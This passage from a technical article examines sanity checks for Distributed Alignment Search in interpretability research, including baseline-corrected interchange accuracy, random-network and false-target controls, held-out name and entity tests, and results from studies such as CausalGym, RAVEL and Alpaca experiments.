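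The random BERT may therefore have failed because its output was stuck, which makes the test weaker than the gap of 0.56 suggests. The test shows that a rotation cannot steer this random network, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a rotation with nearly 200,000 free parameters could fit a false pattern in a network that responds to swaps. A fairer test would shift the random network's output threshold until the network gave each answer to half of the unmodified inputs, then run the search. Reporting how often the swap changes the network's answer would also show whether the output was stuck.

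### Correcting for answers that need no swap

Raw scores are also hard to compare because, for some counterfactual pairs, the correct output is the same with or without the intervention. This happens, for example, when the base and source share the variable's value. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, where they used DAS on transformers that infer a hidden rule from examples. In one of their tasks, the rule determines how potions change stones, and changing one part of the rule sometimes leaves the resulting stone the same.

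Their remedy is to run the network on the base inputs without any swap and count how often its answers match the counterfactual labels. This share is the no-intervention baseline, and the corrected score is

corrected IIA = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The corrected score is 0 when the swap gives as many right answers as making no swap, and 1 when every answer is right. If the swap turns a share g of all pairs from wrong to right and a share l from right to wrong, the corrected score is (g − l)/(1 − baseline), which is negative when l is larger than g.

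In the two-neuron network for "and", leaving the neurons unchanged matches the algorithm on 12 of 16 pairs. Swapping the first neuron matches it on 15 of 16, or 94%, which gives a corrected score of (0.9375 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.75. This means the swap correctly changed three of the four answers it had to change. For the random equality network with 4,096 neurons, the baseline is about 50%, so a raw score of 64% becomes a corrected score of 0.28.

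Trained and untrained networks need separate baselines. Suppose a researcher keeps only pairs in which the swap should change the answer, with the two answers equally common. Without the swap, a trained network that solves the task scores 0%, because its ordinary answer is always the wrong one. An untrained network that always outputs True scores 50%. An IIA of 50% then means the map raised accuracy by 50 percentage points in the trained network and not at all in the untrained one.

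The baseline must also use the same measure as the score. If the random BERT's 0.393 is a macro-averaged F1, its baseline is 0.333 and the corrected score is 0.09. Using 0.5 as the baseline would give −0.21 and wrongly suggest that DAS reduced performance.

Correcting for the baseline removes credit for answers the map would get right at baseline, but not for those it gets right by overfitting. Researchers therefore still need to run the search on an untrained network and compare its corrected score with the trained network's corrected score.

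### Randomising one layer at a time

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised their classifiers gradually, from the output down. The BERT replication likewise starts by randomising the classifier, the small part that turns the last activation into an answer. It then randomises the 12 layers as well, adding one at a time from layer 11 to layer 0. The swap stays at layer 9.

| Random parts | Task F1 | IIA |
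|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

With a random classifier, the network's own performance drops to 0.760 while IIA barely changes. The author presumably trained a new map at each step, since a map carried over from the intact network could hardly do better than the damaged network itself. The post takes this as evidence that the causal structure is in the representations, not the classifier. The map is also compensating for damage, since the activations at layer 9 are intact and the search only has to find a subspace in which the swaps push the random classifier towards the right answer.

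The next two steps are harder to reconcile with the post's conclusion that DAS passed. With layers 10 and 11 and the classifier random, no learned weights remain between the swap and the output. The network gives the same answer to every unmodified input, so it cannot be running the MoNLI algorithm. Yet IIA is 0.699, which becomes 0.55 after correction if the score is an F1 with a floor of 0.333. In that case, more than half of the possible improvement came from a linear map that used learned activations to steer random layers. Unlike the fully random BERT, this network had activations that differed enough between inputs for a swap to change the answer.

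IIA drops to nearly one half when the layers at and just below the swap are also random. Randomising layer 7 brings it close to the floor. The original results fit this pattern, since the algorithm with both variables reached only 67% at layer 7 of the trained BERT but 100% at layer 9. Much of what the map depends on seems to form between those layers.

From layer 7 down, the scores vary between 0.328 and 0.416. The post describes the decline as monotonic, which is not quite right, but the later fluctuations are about as large as the differences between seeds on the trained network.

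Randomising layers from the top down tests whether DAS needs learned layers after the swap. The experiment did not include the reverse, with random layers up to layer 9 and learned layers above. That version would keep the learned layers that respond to negation and entailment, and test whether a rotation can supply those variables from the activations of untrained layers. It might be the stricter check on the map, although the learned layers would receive activations unlike any they received in training.

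Another option is to adapt Adebayo and colleagues' other test, in which they trained a classifier on randomly permuted labels so that it had realistic weights but could only memorise. Doing the same for DAS would give a network whose output changes but which has never learned the rule.

### Earlier checkpoints

Checkpoints from early in training avoid some of the oddities of random weights. The architecture, the pairs and the capacity of the map are the same at every checkpoint, so a change in IIA must come from the network's weights or from luck in the search. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks, applies DAS to checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to track two difficult constructions. One is the licensing of words such as "ever", which need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. The other is the link between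 a question word and the gap it leaves, as in "what did she eat". The mechanisms for both appeared in discrete stages.

A sudden rise like this is hard to attribute to the map, because the map could fit just as much before the rise. Non-linear maps can score perfectly from the start, so for them it is more useful to track the map's complexity, as Sutter and colleagues did in their Pythia experiments.

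An early checkpoint, however, may already encode which words are frequent or similar, and a map can use that information. Comparing it with a later checkpoint therefore isolates only what the training in between added. To measure the full effect of training, the later checkpoint has to be compared with random weights.

The comparison also fails if the search does not work on either network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to two checkpoints of a model that does four-digit arithmetic, to look for the carry into a column. Every swap should change exactly one digit of the answer, and only the exact counterfactual answer counts, so a model that solves the problems would score zero without a swap. On held-out problems, DAS reached 1.6% for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other. Scores were similarly low on the problems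 used to choose the map, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the maps had not overfitted. The search had mostly found nothing, even though both networks were trained. A low score on random weights can also come from a failed search, and a researcher who stops searching the untrained network too early will make the trained one look better than it is.

### Random subspaces in a trained network

Researchers can also keep the network unchanged and randomise the map. *Interchange Interventions & DAS*, a set of notes on the method, proposes comparing the learned subspace with a random one of the same dimension. This takes almost no compute, since neither the network nor the random subspace needs training.

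Any sensible map beats the control when k is small, but even a correct map may not when k is large. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace transfers a fraction k/d of the difference along any given direction. For 256 of BERT's 768 dimensions, that fraction is a third, and it varies by only about two percentage points between random subspaces. Suppose the network stores a two-valued variable on one direction and changes its answer halfway between the two values. Swapping a random 256-dimensional subspace would then almost never change the answer, while swapping a random 512-dimensional one almost always would.

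A related control in the original paper replaces the learned rotation with the closest alignment to whole neurons. For the algorithm with both variables, it scored 51% at all three BERT layers tested. This control and the random subspace both show that the choice of subspace matters in the trained network. Neither can measure overfitting, because neither is trained on the counterfactual pairs. The untrained network is a better control for overfitting because the search has the same chance to fit the pairs there as in the trained network.

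Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, the autoencoders' standard scores are similar for trained and random Pythia models. The BERT post argues that DAS avoids this problem because its swaps must change the output as a specific algorithm predicts, and because its map is orthogonal. The results for non-linear maps on untrained models suggest that the first requirement is not enough without an orthogonal map, and the results for the wide equality network suggest that even both requirements together can fail.

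A large gap between trained and random networks can also come from something other than the hypothesised variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found for word entailment in BERT. They could split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a pair of word identities. In the equality network, the same procedure stayed at chance, so the left equality there did not break down into the identities of its objects. Both trained networks would have scored well above random ones, but only the equality network stored the relation itself.

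## Giving the map a false target

A map may fail on an untrained network because no swap can change that network's output, as probably happened with the random BERT. Researchers can avoid this problem by running DAS on the trained network with the same layer, subspace dimension and number of pairs, but with labels from a target that the network is unlikely to represent. If the map fits this false target nearly as well as the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence about the network.

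### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check for probes. One of its probes predicts a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

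They define selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise tags for most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not improve selectivity.

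Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

The way a researcher makes the false labels determines which shortcut a control task measures. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning will produce the right answer. Copying works more often for early steps, so a probe could score well by recognising the step. One control gives all activations at a step the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the step. Another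 shuffles the real labels among the activations at each step, so the step still predicts the success rate, but differences between activations at the same step no longer predict the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control.

A map can be highly selective because it computes the property itself, even when the network does not encode it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. The RevNet that exceeded 80% on the untrained equality network had a general rule for comparing objects. It could only have scored about 50% on new objects with random labels, so its selectivity would have been about 30 points even though the network was untrained.

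Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, although it looked highly selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions whether a control score reflects the probe alone. Activations that make words easy to recognise also make their tags easy to memorise.

### Control tasks for swaps

*CausalGym* applied the idea to interventions. The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, 28 of them adapted from the earlier SyntaxGym collection. Each task has pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A successful swap makes the model continue the base sentence with the word that fits the source sentence.

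The benchmark compares seven ways of choosing a single direction to swap. DAS trains the direction on the model's output. A linear probe learns to distinguish the two classes of sentence by their activations, and the difference-in-means method uses the direction from one class's average activation to the other's. Each method gets 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task.

The score is a log odds-ratio, which measures how far the swap moves the model from the base's word towards the source's:

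score = log [p(base word) / p(source word) before the swap × p(source word) / p(base word) after it]

If the model gives "is" nine times the probability of "are" before the swap, and "are" nine times the probability of "is" after it, the score is log(9 × 9), or about 4.4. A swap with no effect scores 0. The overall score uses the highest-scoring part of the sentence at each layer and averages those scores over the layers.

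For the control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the right words with "dog" and "give" but kept the two classes of sentence. In the gender task, sentences that should continue with "he" now had the label "dog", and those that should continue with "she" had "give". They subtracted the control score from the real one at each layer and position before computing the overall score. These are the averages over all tasks for four of the nine Pythia models:

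| Model | DAS, raw score | Probe, raw score | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had the highest raw score at every model size, more than twice the probe's. After the correction, the probe scored higher than DAS in every model from 160M upwards, and difference-in-means also did so in the three largest. In the 6.9B model, the correction removed about three quarters of the DAS score. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

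This comparison favors the probe over DAS, because DAS is trained on outputs and can therefore fail the control task. The probe is trained only to identify which class a sentence belongs to, and the classes are the same in both tasks, so it can't learn to produce "dog" or "give". It should pass with a control score close to zero whether or not the model uses the direction it finds.

The control also leaves part of the real target in place, because sentences about men and women still differ in a feature that the model represents. Only the output words are arbitrary. A high control score therefore shows that DAS can connect a real distinction to words the model would not otherwise link to it. To test whether DAS can invent a distinction, a researcher would have to assign the sentences to classes at random as well.

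### Effects larger than a full swap

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared the published *CausalGym* scores with those for swapping the whole activation at the same place. The raw DAS scores were a median of two to three times as high as those for the full swap, which is odd because DAS swaps only one direction and the full swap includes that direction.

Swapping part of an activation can change the output more than swapping all of it. Suppose the output depends only on the first of an activation's two numbers, and the source's activation differs from the base's by (1, 3). Swapping the whole activation moves the output by 1. Swapping only the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), changes the activation by (2, 2) and moves the output by 2. The rest of the difference is (−1, 1), which would have moved the output back by 1.

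Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore beat the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the other way. If the output depends on one direction, the best part moves it

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

times as far as the full swap, where θ is the angle between that direction and the average difference between source and base. Just before the output, they measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

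Cross-entropy pushes DAS towards this maximum, because the loss keeps falling until the model is certain of the source's word. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with a squared error whose target is the effect of the full swap. With this loss, the effect of DAS just before the output was within 7.2% of the full swap's effect in three quarters of cases. The network and the type of map were the same, so most of the excess must have come from the training objective.

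The *CausalGym* control probably measures much the same excess. The model should be hardly more likely to continue with "give" after a sentence about a woman than after one about a man, so a full swap should barely affect the choice between "dog" and "give". Almost any control score that DAS achieves would therefore exceed what the network's own activations would produce.

A control score measures how far DAS can shift the model's output toward arbitrary words, whereas a full swap measures how much the whole activation at that place affects the output for the real words. The difference matters for maps of where a model processes a feature, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS also changes outputs at places where the full swap has no significant effect. When they rebuilt one such map for the 1B Pythia model, it still supported the path that *CausalGym* had inferred for negation and words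 like "any".

### False targets on BERT

*CausalGym* tests a single direction, which has few free parameters. The BERT experiment in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* uses a far larger map, with about eight free parameters per training pair. The post tests two false targets on the trained BERT, using the same settings as for the real target. The first keeps the bases and sources but shuffles the labels among them. The second replaces each example's values for negation and word entailment with two random truth values and computes the counterfactual labels from those.

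| Target | IIA | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 0.952 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.507 | 679.7 |
| Random truth values | 0.503 | 2,372.5 |

The post concludes that the rotation is not powerful enough to fit arbitrary targets. The losses support this more directly than the IIAs do. Shuffling removes any rule connecting a pair to its label, so even a lookup table with unlimited memory would score 50% on new pairs. But a map that had memorised its training pairs would have a loss near zero, and the loss for shuffled labels was almost nine times the loss for the real ones. The post does not explain the scale of the losses, and training lasted only five passes over the data. Still, an ordinary run of DAS apparently did not memorise 24,000 arbitrary labels, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the 0.952.

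The random truth values are also easy to reject because the false algorithm does not solve the task. Its output is unrelated to BERT's ordinary answer, so the two disagree on about half of the examples before any swap. Even if a map found a subspace that held one of the random values, and swapping it flipped BERT's answer exactly when the value changed, the map would be right only half the time, because the answer it flipped was already unrelated to the false algorithm's. A serious hypothesis does not have this problem, since researchers only test algorithms that give the right answers on ordinary inputs.

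The random values also belong to whole examples rather than to words. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random tag so that a probe could memorise the tags and reuse them in new sentences. They contrast this with labels drawn separately for each example, which have no structure to learn. By Cover's formula, one direction in BERT's 768 dimensions can fit almost none of the possible labellings of MoNLI's 2,678 sentence pairs.

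A stricter control would assign a random entailment relation to each pair of words and keep it the same in every sentence. DAS might do well on this target, because Geiger and colleagues found that its subspace for word entailment in BERT actually held the identities of the two words. A map could use those identities to look up an arbitrary relation as easily as a true one. But this target would also contradict many of BERT's ordinary answers, so a low score would not show that DAS can reject a plausible alternative. The post acknowledges that it tested only obviously wrong targets.

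### Two algorithms for one task

Sutter and colleagues tested plausible rivals on small networks. Their task has six objects in three pairs. Let L, M and R stand for whether the left, middle and right pairs are equal. The answer is True when L and M are both true or M and R are both true. By the distributive law of logic, this is the same as M and (L or R), so there are two natural algorithms:

- And-Or-And stores "L and M" and "M and R", and answers True if at least one of them is true.
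- And-Or stores M and "L or R", and answers True if both are true.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use And-Or-And and another to use And-Or. The training method, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, reverses DAS by fixing the location of each variable and training the network until swaps there have the right effect. The second hidden layer had 24 neurons, 12 for each variable. A quarter of the training examples were ordinary inputs, and the rest swapped one variable, the other, or both. After training, both networks solved more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues then froze the networks and searched for both algorithms in each.

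| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA at the second layer, linear map | IIA at the second layer, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | About 75% | Almost as high |
| And-Or | And-Or | Near-perfect | Perfect |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | About 65% | Perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but the wrong one still scored above chance. Half of the swaps should change the answer, so making no swaps gives an IIA of about 50%. Correcting for this baseline turns 75% into 0.5 and 65% into 0.3. A researcher who tested only And-Or on the And-Or-And network would have found 75%, far above any score from random labels. Without the right algorithm's near-perfect score for comparison, they might have reported that the network partly implements And-Or.

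One pair of inputs shows what the wrong algorithm demands of the network:

| Input | L and M | M and R | M | L or R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: only the left pair is equal | False | False | False | True | False |
| Source: only the middle pair is equal | False | False | True | False | False |

Under And-Or, taking M from the source should change the base's answer to True, because M and "L or R" are then both true. But the two variables that And-Or-And stores have the same values for both inputs. If the layer encoded only those variables, the base and source would have identical activations, and no map could change the answer. The non-linear map's success suggests that the layer also encodes some information about the original objects, and that the map computed M from it.

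These networks provide stronger evidence than ordinary trained ones because researchers trained them to use a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also studied networks trained on the same task without a prescribed algorithm. In the later layers of those networks, linear maps gave a higher IIA for And-Or than for And-Or-And, where it approached 50%. But the IIA for And-Or-And had risen and then fallen during training. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that the networks may use And-Or-And, at first in a simple form and later in a non-linear one. IIA alone cannot confirm or rule out this hypothesis.

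Untrained networks also provide a test with a known answer, since they have learned no algorithm, but they don't solve the task and may barely respond to swaps. Networks trained to use one algorithm have neither problem. When a non-linear map gives both algorithms the same score on these networks, it has failed to identify the one that the researchers trained in. The linear map's success on them may not carry over to ordinary networks, because training had put each variable in its own group of neurons, where even the identity map could find it.

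### Networks that fit several algorithms

Two algorithms can also both score perfectly when the map is not overfitted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for alignments by trying every group of neurons and many ways of assigning its activations to the values of a variable, rather than by using gradient descent.

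Two algorithms were tested by hand on an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The tests found 159 different alignments with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. The search used no rotation or trained map, so the restrictions that keep DAS from overfitting would not have removed this ambiguity.

Larger networks were more ambiguous, with the median number of perfect alignments rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unclear how far these numbers apply there.

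Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Many of the 159 alignments place the same algorithm in different neurons. Two algorithms can also both be right if one is a less detailed version of the other. For hierarchical equality, an algorithm that stores only the left equality is compatible with one that stores both. But Méloux and colleagues keep the level of detail fixed, and count two explanations as incompatible if they differ in the algorithm or its location. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to choose between such explanations.

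A high IIA therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that swapping a particular subspace at a particular layer changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If arbitrary labels score at chance and their training loss stays high, the researcher can also discount memorisation. If a rival that solves the same task scores much lower after an equally thorough search, the researcher has reason to prefer the tested algorithm to that rival. But showing that the network uses only this algorithm would require testing all the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 for XOR alone, even when they allowed only formulas up to three levels deep.

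## Testing the map on held-out pairs

Controls that use untrained networks or false targets require a second search. Researchers can also test the map they already have on held-out pairs, which are counterfactual pairs not used to train it. The meaning of a good score depends on how the held-out pairs differ from the training pairs. A held-out pair may combine two sentences that both appeared in training, or it may include a new sentence made entirely of words from training.

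### From new pairings to new formats

One IOI template with 100 names gives 19,800 sentences and about 392 million pairs of base and source sentences. A map could succeed on its training pairs by storing a lookup table. Such tables could vary widely in size, and each would fail a different test.

| What is new in the test | What a memorising map could have stored | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of base and source | The right output for each pair | Up to 392 million |
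| The sentence | The pattern of each sentence, ABAB or ABBA | 19,800 |
| The names | How the activation represents each name | 100 |
| The template, context or answer words | How this one format arranges the names and the answer | One rule |

The easiest test uses new pairings of sentences that appeared in training. It detects a lookup table like the one in the proof, which fixes the result of each swap separately. Researchers who draw training and test pairs at random from the same sentences are running this test, perhaps without realising it. A million random swaps cover only about 0.3% of the possible pairs, so nearly every test pair is new. But each sentence appears in about a hundred training swaps, so almost no test sentence is new. A map that had memorised the pattern of every sentence would therefore pass.

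Holding out sentences catches that map, but the training set still includes every name. Each name occurs in 396 of the 19,800 sentences, so if the researcher holds out a fifth of the sentences at random, about 317 with each name remain in the training set. A map can still learn to recognise the hundred names and determine the pattern from whether the repeated name came first or second.

Testing on new names reveals this shortcut but means discarding a lot of data. With 50 names for training and the other 50 for testing, each group yields 4,900 sentences, and the researcher must discard the 10,000 that mix the two groups. The researcher can also pair bases from one group with sources from the other. If swaps fail only when the source has unfamiliar names, the map probably cannot read the pattern from new names. If they fail only when the base has unfamiliar names, the problem is in writing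 the pattern into the base.

The last kind of test changes the template, the surrounding text or the answer words. A map may work only when the names appear in certain positions, or it may just push the output towards particular words, such as "yes" and "no".

This order reflects how much a map could have memorised, but not how well the tests detect a map that computes the variable itself. For example, the RevNet that compared objects in place of the untrained equality network also compared new ones. New entities are a much stronger test when the variable is a fact. No general rule gives the country of an unfamiliar city, so apart from clues in the spelling, a map that succeeds on new cities has to get the country from the network.

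Low scores on new pairs are also ambiguous, since the network itself may perform poorly on the new names or format. The researcher therefore needs to know the network's accuracy on the same inputs without interventions before attributing the low scores to the map.

### Choosing the settings on separate pairs

As with the subspace dimension, a researcher who picks the layer or random seed by its test score has fitted it to the test pairs. This overfitting is worse when the test set is small. On 64 pairs with two equally common answers, the best of twenty random guessers would score about 62% on average, compared with 53% on 1,000 pairs. A separate tuning set (also called a validation or development set) avoids this, because the researcher runs only the chosen map on the test pairs.

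The tuning pairs should differ from the training pairs in the same way the test pairs do. Suppose the test pairs use new names but the tuning pairs reuse names from training. A map with a larger subspace that has memorised those names may then score better in tuning than a more general map with a smaller subspace, and the researcher will choose it. The final test would reveal the mistake, but if the researcher used that result to pick another map, the test set would no longer be held out.

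### New names on an untrained language model

In their main IOI experiments, Sutter and colleagues used training and evaluation data that shared names but no sentences. They repeated the experiment on the 410M Pythia model, at layer 12, with no names in common between the two sets.

| Pythia-410M | Map | New sentences, shared names | New sentences, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-linear | Perfect | No alignment found |
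| Trained | Non-linear | Near-perfect | Perfect |
| Trained | Linear | Close to 100% | Reasonably high |

The non-linear map distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one only when the held-out pairs use new names. The test is one of the few that separate the two models without restricting the map to linear functions. In the main text, Sutter and colleagues mention only that the map fails to generalise to new names. They report its success on the trained model in the appendix, but that result is just as important, because the test would be useless if every map failed it.

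This probably happened because the map had learned a table of names. In an untrained model, the vector for each name is random, so the vector for "Juana" reveals nothing about the vector for "Kristi". The map can still learn each vector separately if there are few enough names. A trained model has to solve the task for any name, so training favors representing the order of the names in a way that doesn't depend on which names they are. Wang and colleagues found a signal of this kind in GPT-2, where a few attention heads (components that move information between word positions) carry the position of the repeated name separately from its identity.

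The RevNet on the untrained equality network learned a general rule for comparison, but the map on the 410M model did not. An object in the equality task is four numbers, and the map saw new objects in every swap. A name in the 410M model comes from a limited list, and its activation has 1,024 numbers, so learning the names is easier than learning to compare arbitrary vectors of that size. If this explains the difference, the result depends on the list being short. With many thousands of invented names in the training data, a flexible map might find the general rule, and testing on new names would then no longer expose it.

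The perfect score on the trained model shows that the RevNet relies on something the model represents in the same way for old and new names. That could be the finished pattern or intermediate information from which the RevNet computes the pattern, so the score also leaves open how much of the computation the RevNet does. The linear map's score is better evidence that the model represents the finished pattern. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task, and it would be worth repeating on the smaller Pythia models that never learned the task but aligned anyway.

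### Prices and Alpaca

In an earlier study, from 2023, Wu and colleagues ran several of these tests on DAS. They gave Alpaca a lower price, an upper price and an amount, all between 0 and 9.99 dollars, and told it to say yes only if the amount lay between the two prices. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right.

The experiment compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly. The table gives each algorithm's best IIA across seven layers, three random seeds, and the word positions from the amount to the end of the prompt. The baseline uses a random rotation in place of the learned one. The last column corrects for the baseline as before.

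| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | Random rotation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | about 50% | 0.80 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | about 50% | 0.72 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 70% | about 60% | 0.25 |
| The two prices as one interval | 72% | about 60% | 0.30 |

The first two algorithms are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two boundaries. The gap between these two algorithms and the other two is large, but it may partly reflect the kind of variable involved. A midpoint or an interval consists of numbers, which are harder to transfer exactly than a yes or no, as the results for the first-object algorithm in hierarchical equality showed.

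They then froze the learned rotations and changed the inputs. In the first test, they trained a rotation on one instruction, with prices of 5.49 and 8.49, and evaluated it with prices of 2.51 and 5.51. In the second, they put unrelated text generated by GPT-4 before the instruction. In the third, Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the original scores |
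|---|---|---|---|
| Prices used in training | 94% | 94% | 0.97 |
| New prices | 95% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Unrelated text before the instruction | 84% | 83% | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" | 84% | 83% | 0.87 |

The new prices are a good test because training used only one lower price, so a map could have learned to detect amounts above 5.49 without using Alpaca's own comparison. With the new prices, that map would misclassify every amount between 2.51 and 5.49, about 30% of the range, but IIA didn't fall.

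The best IIA in each row can come from a different layer and position, so a map that failed in its original place could go unnoticed if another one happened to do well. The correlations help detect this because they compare the scores at all layers and positions with those from the main experiment. The lowest correlation, for "True" and "False", rises to 0.92 without the top three layers at the last word position, where IIA dropped. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model combines its result with the answer words in those layers. The map there had probably captured the word "yes" or "no" rather than the comparison behind it, and no test with the original answer words could have distinguished the two.

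Another of their tests, on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, is harder to interpret. IIA still reached 71%. Wu and colleagues compare this with the model's 0% accuracy on those inputs and infer that it uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. But 0% is the wrong baseline for a task with two answers. When the swap should reverse the correct answer, Alpaca's original wrong answer already matches the label, so an intervention that changes nothing is counted as correct. If half of the swaps should reverse the answer, the baseline is 50%.

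They also ran two random controls. The first replaced the learned rotation for the two-boundary algorithm with a random one, which lowered IIA from 83% to 53% at one of the best positions, in layer 10. The second ran the whole search on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B model (the architecture behind Alpaca) with random weights. That model hardly ever outputs yes or no, so it gets almost nothing right, yet IIA reached as high as 69%, depending on the word position.

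Always giving the more common answer would have scored 66%. The map could make the random model output "yes" or "no", but could not control which. It could equally make the model output "dog" or "give". A researcher who compared 69% with the model's near-zero accuracy would have mistaken this for a large effect.

The random model's IIA fell to 0% on all the transfer tests. The map had learned a way to produce "yes" that worked only for the exact prompts in training. Wu and colleagues add that the map scored 0% on a second random model with different weights. This result is not very informative, because a map for one trained model would presumably fail on another too.

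### New cities and new sentences in RAVEL

The Alpaca tests changed the instruction but had no list of entities to hold out. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset that tests new entities and new contexts separately. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 563 to 3,552 entities of each type and at least 50 prompt templates. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same templates in all three groups. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

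The score is the average of two success rates. The first is how often swapping the subspace for an attribute, such as continent, changes the answer to a question about that attribute. The second is how often the swap leaves answers about other attributes, such as language or time zone, unchanged. If the model answers every unmodified prompt correctly, a method that changes nothing scores at least 50%, because it never disturbs the other attributes.

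Huang and colleagues compared these methods on the language model Llama2-7B:

| Method | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS with multi-task training | 60.1% | 65.6% |

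DAS does almost as well on new entities as on new contexts, which is reassuring because a map that had memorised cities would do worse on new ones. But neither score is far above 50%. DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, so nothing in its loss discourages side effects. Swapping the subspace it learned for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS adds training pairs where the swap should leave the answer unchanged. This raised the score by 8.3 points on new contexts but only 3.6 on new entities, so what the map learned about avoiding side effects seems to depend partly on the entities in the training pairs.

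The difference between early and later layers of Llama2-7B resembles the difference between the untrained and trained Pythia models. In the early layers, multi-task DAS found subspaces for a city's country that failed on new cities. From about layer 8, the subspaces transferred the country well, and the best overall score came at layer 16, once they also left the other attributes unchanged. Plausibly, the early layers mostly represent which city the prompt names, so a map can learn a table from cities to countries. By the later layers, the model would have retrieved the country, which the map can use for cities outside its training data.

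Huang and colleagues evaluated each method at all 32 layers and reported its highest score on the test data, although RAVEL has a development set that could be used for choosing the layer. All the methods had the same advantage, so the ranking is probably sound, but the scores are slightly too high.

### MIB and its private test set

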